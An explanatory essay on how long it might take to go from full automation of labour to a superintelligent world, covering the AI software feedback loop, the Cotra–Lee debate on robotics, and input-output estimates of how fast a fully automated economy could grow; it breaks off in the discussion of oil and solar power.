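# How long from full automation of labour to a superintelligent world, and what would show that it had arrived

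## What is being timed, and from when to when?

Full automation of labour is the point at which machines can do every human job, physical and cognitive, at least as well and as cheaply as people can. Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than the best humans, and than human organisations, at virtually all cognitive work. A superintelligent world is one in which superintelligence has transformed technology and the physical economy. Economists, philosophers and AI forecasters disagree about how long it would take to get from full automation to such a world, with answers ranging from a few years to never.

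The short answers rest on the idea that machines able to do all work can also build more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) estimates that physical output would double roughly once a year, even with no new technology. The long answers come mostly from growth economists, who think the tasks that are hardest to speed up will hold back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites work by two of them, Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, suggesting that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The answer could also be "never". In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, one participant thought AI that could keep itself going without people was nearly imminent, and the other thought it might never happen.

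Estimates differ partly because people disagree about robots, factories and bottlenecks, but also in good part because they choose different start and end points.

### Where the clock starts

Most AI forecasts concern cognitive work, roughly anything a person could do at a computer. One common milestone is top-expert AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually every such task. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that such AI, able to do all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likewise defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by non-physical tasks alone. A system could meet either standard and still be unable to rewire a house. Full automation of labour is more demanding because it also requires machines that can do physical work.

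Full automation can mean that machines could do every job or that they actually do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used the first meaning when they surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their definition requires only that, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. It leaves aside work where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury, and tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. They suspect that some respondents thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or slipped back into forecasting adoption.

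Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes grading automation by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the humans left. In farming today, output would fall by 100%, even with tractors. Cotra calls it *adequacy* when the machines could barely keep the sector running alone, and *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise without the people, as in chess, where a strong program already plays better without a human partner. Cotra estimates that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years.

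Cotra also defines a related milestone, self-sufficient AI, as AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and multiply if no human did any work. Reaching it depends on use as well as ability. If people still build and repair the power stations, an AI that could do so with robots is not yet self-sufficient, because the robots are not in place. Cotra counts this dependence on use as a strength of the definition. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and says that anyone who strongly disagrees has an important disagreement with her about the future, not just about words.

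### Where it stops

The end point has at least three senses. In the narrowest, it is the moment a superintelligent system first exists. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from the wording "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) quantifies the margin. It requires a superintelligence to be ahead of the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best human and a median professional in the field. A single company could reach this end point while the roads and hospitals outside were still unchanged.

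A second sense, the superintelligent world proper, requires the machine's inventions to have remade the physical economy, with new kinds of factories, power sources and materials in general use.

The third stops the clock only when a specific achievement is complete, such as the end of disease or the settlement of the solar system. A marker is an achievement proposed as evidence that superintelligence is driving the world, and completing one can take far longer than making it possible. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980.

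With the narrowest end point, the interval could be negative. AI might improve AI software, producing better AI researchers that improve the software again. This software feedback loop needs no robots, so it could produce a superintelligence while plumbers and nurses still had jobs. Two people may therefore hold the same view even if one says that superintelligence will come before full automation and the other says that the transformed world will come decades after it.

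### Good's argument and Bostrom's three speeds

Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that a machine might help to write its own programs. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, developed the idea into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine could far surpass every human at all intellectual activities, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge quotes this forecast in the essay *The Coming Technological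 Singularity*.

The forecast failed. The argument doesn't depend on it, but the argument gives only a reason why one machine would lead to a better one, with no estimate of whether each step would take a week or a generation.

Bostrom took up the missing part in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence and its effects, and Bostrom sorted the possibilities by length: slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives the equation behind the classification:

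rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. At first the effort comes from human engineers. After a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so the effort grows as the system gets smarter. If recalcitrance then stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage in each period. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount in each period. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one.

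The answer depends on how close crossover is, and the reading-group summary finds the case for its being close weak. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff also use it, perhaps for a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5% of their working time, so they save 0.05% of that time and make their next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but far too weak to matter. A project reaches crossover only when its products supply most of what it needs, which is hard while it still buys chips, power and expertise from others.

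According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people still find an overnight explosion (Bostrom's fastest category) plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. "Fast" has come to mean months or a few years, and "slow" can mean as little as five to twenty years, so older and newer uses of the words are hard to compare.

### Different intervals under one name

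In 2023, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, by Tom Davidson, put about 50% on a takeoff of less than three years, measured from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. This interval starts well before full automation of labour, and its endpoint requires no robots. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that it would take less than three years to get from AI that can replace a leading project's whole coding staff to superintelligence in the narrow sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the pace of invention instead, and argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

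80,000 Hours separates three stages that timeline estimates often combine: an intelligence explosion in AI itself, a technological explosion in research generally, and an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. The "faster" camp it describes expects the intelligence explosion to take 3–12 months, with the industrial explosion accelerating afterwards. The "slower" camp expects all three to accelerate together over 5–20 years. Estimates of "under a year" and "fifteen years" can therefore be compatible, if the first is for the intelligence explosion and the second is for the industrial one. The two camps do disagree about the software feedback loop, which the slower camp thinks won't work.

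*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six end points that people mean when they talk about timelines. They include the development of a particular system, an impact in the physical world, and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That moment might come long before an AI system has cured any disease.

### What has to happen in between

The interval is easier to estimate in stages. People or machines have to invent a product and build the equipment to make it. Many products need testing, and all of them take time to spread into use. Projects in space also require travel time. The Voyager 2 probe took twelve years to reach Neptune.

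AI would speed up some of these more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect invention to accelerate most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Building involves a construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a factory or machine and getting its first output. Testing can require a minimum time that greater intelligence can't shorten. For example, a trial that measures survival after five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign they can trust. Spreading into use depends on customers, regulators and scheduling. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after the final-stage trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings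 at least 15 days ahead.

For any one product, some of this has to happen in order. People have to invent a drug before they can test it, and build a ship before it can leave. Other parts overlap. Invention continues while factories are being built, and in 2020 vaccine makers produced doses before their trials had finished.

Suppose a drug takes two years to invent, six to test, four to build factories for and three to reach everyone who needs it. Done one after another, these steps take 15 years. Building the factories during the trials cuts the total to 11. If AI then makes the invention ten times as fast, the total falls to a little over nine years. Building the factories faster would save no time, because they would already be finished before the trials ended. The total time depends on the longest chain of steps that cannot overlap, so speeding up a step outside that chain doesn't change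 the finishing date.

### What a growth rate does in ten years

The usual measure of the building part is the growth rate of output, and small differences in that rate compound into enormous differences in output. Doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. It equals about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous annual growth rate, which treats growth as compounding at every instant instead of once a year. Growth of 30% a year corresponds to a continuous rate of about 26%, so output doubles in about 0.69 / 0.26 years, or a little over two and a half years.

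| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 1.01 | about 6,900 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | about 230 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | 26 years |
| 100% (doubles yearly) | 1 year | 1,024 | 10 years |

The top row is roughly the pace that 80,000 Hours gives for the agricultural era, and 3% is close to the modern world's. Growth of 30% a year or more is called explosive growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine whether AI could accelerate growth tenfold in this way, and compare this to the effect of the Industrial Revolution.

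The table assumes a steady growth rate from the first day. A real economy would not manage this, because it would first have to shift its effort towards making machines. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that energy production could double within about four years of full automation, and double again in roughly two more. If output followed the same path and then doubled every year, it would be 64 times its starting level after a decade, compared with 1,024 times if it had doubled every year from the start.

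## Would superintelligence come before the last human jobs are automated?

People do AI research almost entirely on computers, so machines could take it over long before they can mend a roof or lift a patient out of bed. If this led to superintelligence before the last jobs were automated, the wait from full automation to a transformed world would probably be shorter.

An example with invented dates shows why. Suppose machines take over AI research in year 0 and produce a superintelligence in year 1. Robots can do every remaining job by year 6, and new kinds of factories have spread through the economy by year 12. Superintelligence then arrives five years before full automation, and the superintelligent world six years after it. Now suppose instead that AI software improves slowly. Robots can do every job by year 10, but superintelligence needs many more chips and arrives in year 15. The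 superintelligent world follows in year 25, fifteen years after full automation. The wait is longer partly because no designs from a superintelligence are ready when the robots arrive.

Superintelligence and a superintelligent world could both arrive before full automation. If a handful of jobs remain unautomated for forty years, a superintelligence might rebuild most of the economy while people are still doing them.

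Which is likely to come first depends on whether better software alone can take AI from human level to superintelligence. If it can't, better and more plentiful chips might. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue that AI could speed up its own development by improving chip technology, and later by running the whole chain that produces chips. They expect these hardware feedback loops to start more gradually than a software one, but think each could raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. So if software alone is not enough, superintelligence would more likely be delayed than ruled out.

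According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That is about five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment. This record is encouraging, but chip factories take years to build, so the fastest forecasts depend on software.

### The software feedback loop

The loop starts when AI can do AI research, which means proposing changes to algorithms, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Each successful change lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which find further changes, and the cycle repeats without new data centres. The first AI workforce would already be large. 80,000 Hours estimates that existing data centres could run the equivalent of millions of competent engineers, while probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier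 AI.

The loop has to overcome diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of software quality takes more work. The returns parameter, usually written *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Quality here means how much a fixed set of chips can do, so when quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

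A hypothetical workforce of AI researchers takes 12 months to do as much research as everyone before it. If *r* is 2, software quality doubles twice in those 12 months, so the same chips can run four times as many researchers. Doubling the total research again takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in six months. If *r* is 0.5, software quality rises only 1.4-fold in the first 12 months, so doubling the total again takes 17 months. If *r* is 1, the workforce and the workload both double, so each doubling of the total takes 12 months.

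| *r* | 1st doubling of total effort | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

This arithmetic ignores improvements that arrive partway through a step, and it sets no upper limit. Any number of doublings in the bottom row would fit into 24 months, so in reality some other constraint would limit them.

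In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) plots this kind of model with hardware held fixed. Software improvement rises steeply five to eight months after AI takes over the research if *r* is far enough above 1, but continues slowly if *r* is below 1. In March 2025, Davidson estimated that the effect would probably fit three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten, as 80,000 Hours reports. Software progress has been letting a given set of chips run about three times as many AI systems each year. Three years of that progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million smarter ones, and ten years of it would multiply their number by about 59,000.

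Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which means efficiency doubles 2.6 times a year. If research inputs doubled twice a year over the same period, *r* would be 1.3, but if they doubled three times a year, it would be about 0.9. A fairly ordinary uncertainty about research inputs is therefore enough to change the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

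### Do experiments hold the loop back?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. The loop multiplies the researchers but not the chips, so each researcher gets a smaller share. If doubling the number of researchers therefore made research only 1.4 times as fast, or half a doubling, progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2, instead of 1.

Training a new model from scratch also takes months, longer than the last step in the table's bottom row. Eth and Davidson (2025) examine both obstacles in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and conclude that possible workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. More efficient algorithms would themselves help a little by reducing the compute some experiments need.

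Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the opposite view of computing power. Their model assumes that algorithms improve as a by-product of investment in compute, so software progress can't accelerate on its own. This assumption is hard to test with historical data, because compute and the length of task AI could complete both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and nobody has seen what happens to algorithms when the supply of chips stops growing.

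A subtler objection is that some algorithms help much more at large scale. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If companies discover an algorithm, scale up their computing power and then measure the gain, they credit software with an improvement that also needed extra chips, which would not be available in a software explosion.

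Davidson thinks this matters little, because companies probably compare models only months apart. In another invented example, a company's 2026 model seems to need 3.3 times less compute than its 2025 methods would have needed, but the gain is only 2.5 times when the methods are retested at the 2025 scale. Davidson calls such a correction small, but on those numbers it would lower *r* by about a quarter, which is enough to matter if the true value is near 1. Companies could settle this by publishing the comparison, as Davidson asks them to.

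Good judgement could partly replace computing power, since researchers who pick the right experiments can run fewer. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) reported that AI had completed projects that would take people months, provided it could easily check its own work. AI was much worse at choosing ideas. On one hard research task, it spent most of its time tweaking and made at most a little over a week's worth of progress. Redwood Research expected AI to need at least several more years, at the current pace, to match top experts at choosing expensive experiments. It also thought that much AI progress comes from fairly unexciting work, which fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up a great deal.

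### The speed-up so far

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since studied Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

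Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether *r* is high enough. AI can double the speed of research even when *r* is below 1, but the speed-up then fades instead of compounding. Frontier companies have also been adding chips throughout, so the doubling does not show what software could do alone.

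OpenAI's data have a similar problem. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at how well OpenAI's models predict held-out text from the company's own codebase after the first stage of training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both more computing power and better algorithms reduce this error, and Redwood Research had been expecting companies to scale up training in 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published a similar falling curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He notes that the measure doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. It can therefore miss software improvements made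 at that stage.

AI is already speeding up AI research substantially, and the case for a software explosion is stronger than when it rested on Good's argument alone. The evidence still doesn't show that the loop would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. In a November 2026 conversation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

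### Cotra's six milestones

Ajeya Cotra's three thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy can apply separately to AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. Production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chips, the factories and machines that make them, and power plants. Research adequacy would mean that AI could make some progress in AI research with no human researchers. Production adequacy is close in meaning to self-sufficient AI.

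In early 2026, Planned Obsolescence judged that AI was very close to research adequacy and had perhaps already reached it. Cotra was not sure anyone would notice when it did, since no company would hand over its research to machines that could barely do it. She thought a team of AI agents left alone would probably get stuck within weeks. Even so, she expected adequacy in the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. She expected supremacy within another year, with millions of AI researchers working instead of thousands of people.

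Cotra expects the AI that comes out of this process to learn new skills, including mining, operating robots and making semiconductors, from far less data than current systems need. Production adequacy, parity and supremacy would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested that top-expert AI might reach that point within a year or two, at first by using human labour to build the robots, but she was quite unsure how hard the physical side would be.

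Redwood Research reports that her median dates were early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Redwood's own median dates were early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for a broader version of production parity that includes winning wars. These forecasts came before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Subtracting the median dates of two milestones overstates the typical wait between them. Each step has some chance of taking far longer than expected, and together these possible delays push back the later milestone's median date by more than the typical wait. For example, Redwood Research's median dates for research parity and top-expert AI were about three and a half years apart, but its median estimate of the time between them was only about 1.75 years, assuming research parity came before 2035.

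Production supremacy would be close to full automation of labour, but jobs judged by how a patient or a child feels about them could remain. Cotra argues that machines would by then have mastered such a wide range of physical skills that people could add nothing to any goal an outsider could check, from generating energy to sending something into space. On this path, superintelligence comes before full automation, because the AI that learns to run the mines and factories already surpasses human researchers.

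The speed of the later steps depends on how much intelligence can substitute for physical trial and error. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring this in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI does all the intellectual work. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it would take a very long time to transform the physical world.

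### Cotra and Lee on machines that need no people

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, holds roughly that view. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not to arrive within 10 years. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%, his median at 50 years, and the chance that it never arrives at 10–20%.

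They disagree much less about the order of events. Cotra reports that Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years, and he expects robot bodies to take longer. He can imagine an AI making all of a society's important decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

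Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, whose simple wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. The hardware needed no breakthrough, so Lee suspects that maintenance, human support and thin profit margins slowed them down. This is good evidence that a working prototype can take a long time to spread, but weaker evidence about machines that could do most jobs, because the profits from those would be far larger.

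Lee calls the human hand "miraculous" for its many touch sensors and precise movements. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. The moderator, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. One reply is that robots can use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to compensate for cameras that are worse than eyes. Cotra thinks poor brains hold robots back more than poor bodies, but asked whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If so, the problem would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows.

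Lee himself weakened the objection by saying that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Robots may also be able to do simple tasks soon. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI-controlled robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, according to Patel.

A human body can work for decades and heal from a cut finger, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Keeping a million such robots working would take about 52 million repairs or replacements a year. Lee considers the need for repair at least as serious a problem as dexterity, and I see no equally direct reply to it in Cotra's case.

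**Scaling up.** Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether to simply extrapolate if production were doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, and assuming none wore out, the total would pass 10 million in about ten years, 100 million in about thirteen and a billion in about seventeen. Lee's range is therefore close to what yearly doubling implies. Cotra's is possible if millions of robots are enough, as she believes, or if production grows faster.

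Current sales can't settle which growth rate to use. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* notes that people buy most humanoid robots for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, but it still counts their rapid growth as some evidence.

Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. He reasoned that thousands of workers have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from failing.

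Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. Lee doubted that the gain would be so large, since replacing the staff of a chip factory might not make it run any faster. Collier and Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories, which now need trained people who are hard to find. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but wasn't sure that automation would remove the bottleneck.

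His thought experiment is harsher than gradual automation, in which AI could learn alongside the experts for years before they left, but those years would still be part of the time automation takes. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. Developers have to wait for that experience to build up, and customers may not want AI to learn while working for them. Even a superintelligence would need some examples, though perhaps fewer.

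The hardest work to automate may be scattered in small amounts across the world. Lee pointed to mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces, where a robot might do 99% of a job and need a person for the rest. That person has to be on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile, so covering every site would take a great many people. Cotra thought a largely robotic AI economy might need only thousands of people, while Lee thought it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to automate many of these odd jobs at around the same time, through training on a broad range of physical tasks, as training on a broad range of text did for essays, conversation and code.

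Superintelligence might also avoid the robot problem. Cotra can imagine it directing laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build airliners but nothing close to a bird that lands on a branch.

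Lee and Cotra would both change their forecasts in response to progress in robots over the next two or three years. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots, because he expects specialised machines to keep needing a person beside them. Cotra would count any automation that reduced the number of people needed to keep AI running. She guesses that tens of millions are needed now.

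## How fast could an economy without human workers grow?

Lee and Cotra disagree about when machines could run an economy by themselves. Once machines can do that, growth depends mostly on how quickly they can make more machines, and ordinary government statistics are detailed enough for a rough estimate of that speed.

If a country built another factory beside every one it has, most of the new ones would stand empty because there wouldn't be enough workers to run them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues in AI Frontiers that this shortage of workers is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, while most of the rest only replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that can build its own workers doesn't have this shortage, so it can put its output back into mines, power stations, factories and robots, and keep doing so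 as it grows.

Rapid physical growth could begin somewhat before labour is fully automated. Binder's growth rates depend on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, but not jobs such as babysitting.

### Input-output tables and the maximum growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that smelters buy, and the column for aircraft lists the aluminium. Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to AI Frontiers, he used them in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used them to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

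John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Each industry's output has three uses if households get nothing. Other industries use some of it up, as a car factory uses steel. Some of it replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, and the rest becomes new capital. If the capital stock is to grow at a rate *g*, the new capital has to equal *g* times the existing stock. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* at which every industry makes enough for all three uses:

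*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. For each unit of output, *A* gives the inputs an industry uses up, *D* the replacements it needs, and *B* the capital it must have in place.

A simple example is an economy that makes only machines and energy. In a year, each machine can either build one new machine, using ten units of energy, or generate ten units of energy. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With 200 machines, the economy grows fastest if 100 build machines and 100 generate energy. The generators produce 1,000 units a year, exactly enough for the other 100 to build 100 new machines. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines and 80 are extra, so the stock grows by 80/200, or 40% a year.

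Any other split gives slower growth. With 150 machines building and 50 generating, there is only enough energy to build 50 machines, and growth drops to 15%. It also drops to 15% with 50 building and 150 generating. An economy with the wrong mix of industries therefore has to change the mix before it can grow at its maximum rate.

The same arithmetic shows which changes matter:

| Change to the two-sector economy | Growth rate | Doubling time |
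|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.7 years |
| Every machine needs a robot that costs a tenth as much as a machine | 35% | 2.0 years |
| New machines wait half a year before they can work | 32.5% | 2.1 years |
| Energy takes twice as many machines to generate | 23% | 3.0 years |
| Every machine produces twice as much, with no extra wear | 90% | 0.8 years |

Robots barely slow this economy, because each one costs little compared with the machine it operates. Expensive energy slows it a lot.

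### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays, does this calculation with 398 sectors instead of two. The figures for inputs come from the US tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, and those for buildings and equipment come from separate government accounts that sort them into roughly 60 types. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and buildings 2–4%. Binder also counted the roads, water systems and public power stations that industry relies on, which raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

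Binder then replaced the workers with hardware. A $30,000 robot body working almost around the clock does the job of about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. Robots and automated office workers also need computing. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people.

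The computing figure is much less certain than the robot one. It relies on a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that a thousand trillion operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, and the top of the estimate's plausible range is 10,000 times the bottom.

The resulting growth rates depend heavily on how hard the equipment works:

| Use of equipment | Growth per year, free labour | Growth per year, central costs (doubling time) | Growth per year, robots and computing 10 times as costly (doubling time) |
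|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.61 | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency: day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.38 | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. All the rates measure physical output rather than gross domestic product (GDP), because the prices used to calculate GDP would collapse if machines made everything, including more machines.

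In the table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by about 40%, so Binder's claim in AI Frontiers that even a rise that large would not affect growth significantly is too strong. But the economy would still double about every two years, compared with every 23 years at today's 3% growth.

In an economy growing at these rates, machinery would rise from today's 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robot manufacturing would be only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Leontief's steel forecast was impressive, but nobody has been able to test the method on a change as large as machinery's 16-fold increase in share.

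The result doesn't seem to depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data had problems, the average was 0.54 a year, the same as the US figure from those tables. The remaining countries ranged from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France.

### Construction lags, ore, oil and solar power

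A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything. An economy that grows by 3% a year loses little from this, but at a growth rate of 0.8, materials tied up for two years could otherwise have multiplied almost fivefold. Binder finds that the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.57 if buildings take a year to complete and equipment takes three months. It falls to 0.46 if the delays are two years for buildings and six months for equipment.

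Materials wait an average of only about half the construction time, because builders use them gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could cut this to between three and six months. When a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives every sector its own delay, instead of using one for buildings and one for everything else, the growth rate changes only from 0.63 to 0.68.

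Copper is probably the metal most likely to slow growth. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines means mining about as much again. The average grade of ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5%, and miners must process twice as much rock whenever the grade halves. Binder estimates that a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much mining equipment in an economy twice the present size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. Beyond that, the grade would approach about 0.1%, below which the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and extraction might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

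Poorer ores make little difference to growth. Steel is the main metal a growing industrial economy uses, and iron ore is plentiful. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the cables have to be thicker. Binder puts the total effect of poorer ores at about 0.02 a year, and calls that an overestimate because the estimate assumes that manufacturers keep using the same materials.

Oil is a bigger problem. The world has used roughly 1,570 billion barrels and has about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels left. According to Binder, about 500 billion barrels went into making the buildings and machines that exist now. Doubling them would take 700–1,000 billion, counting the fuel that everything else burns in the meantime. Multiplying them by five would take 2,500–3,500 billion, which is more than remains. Coal could support many more doublings, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic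 for the climate.

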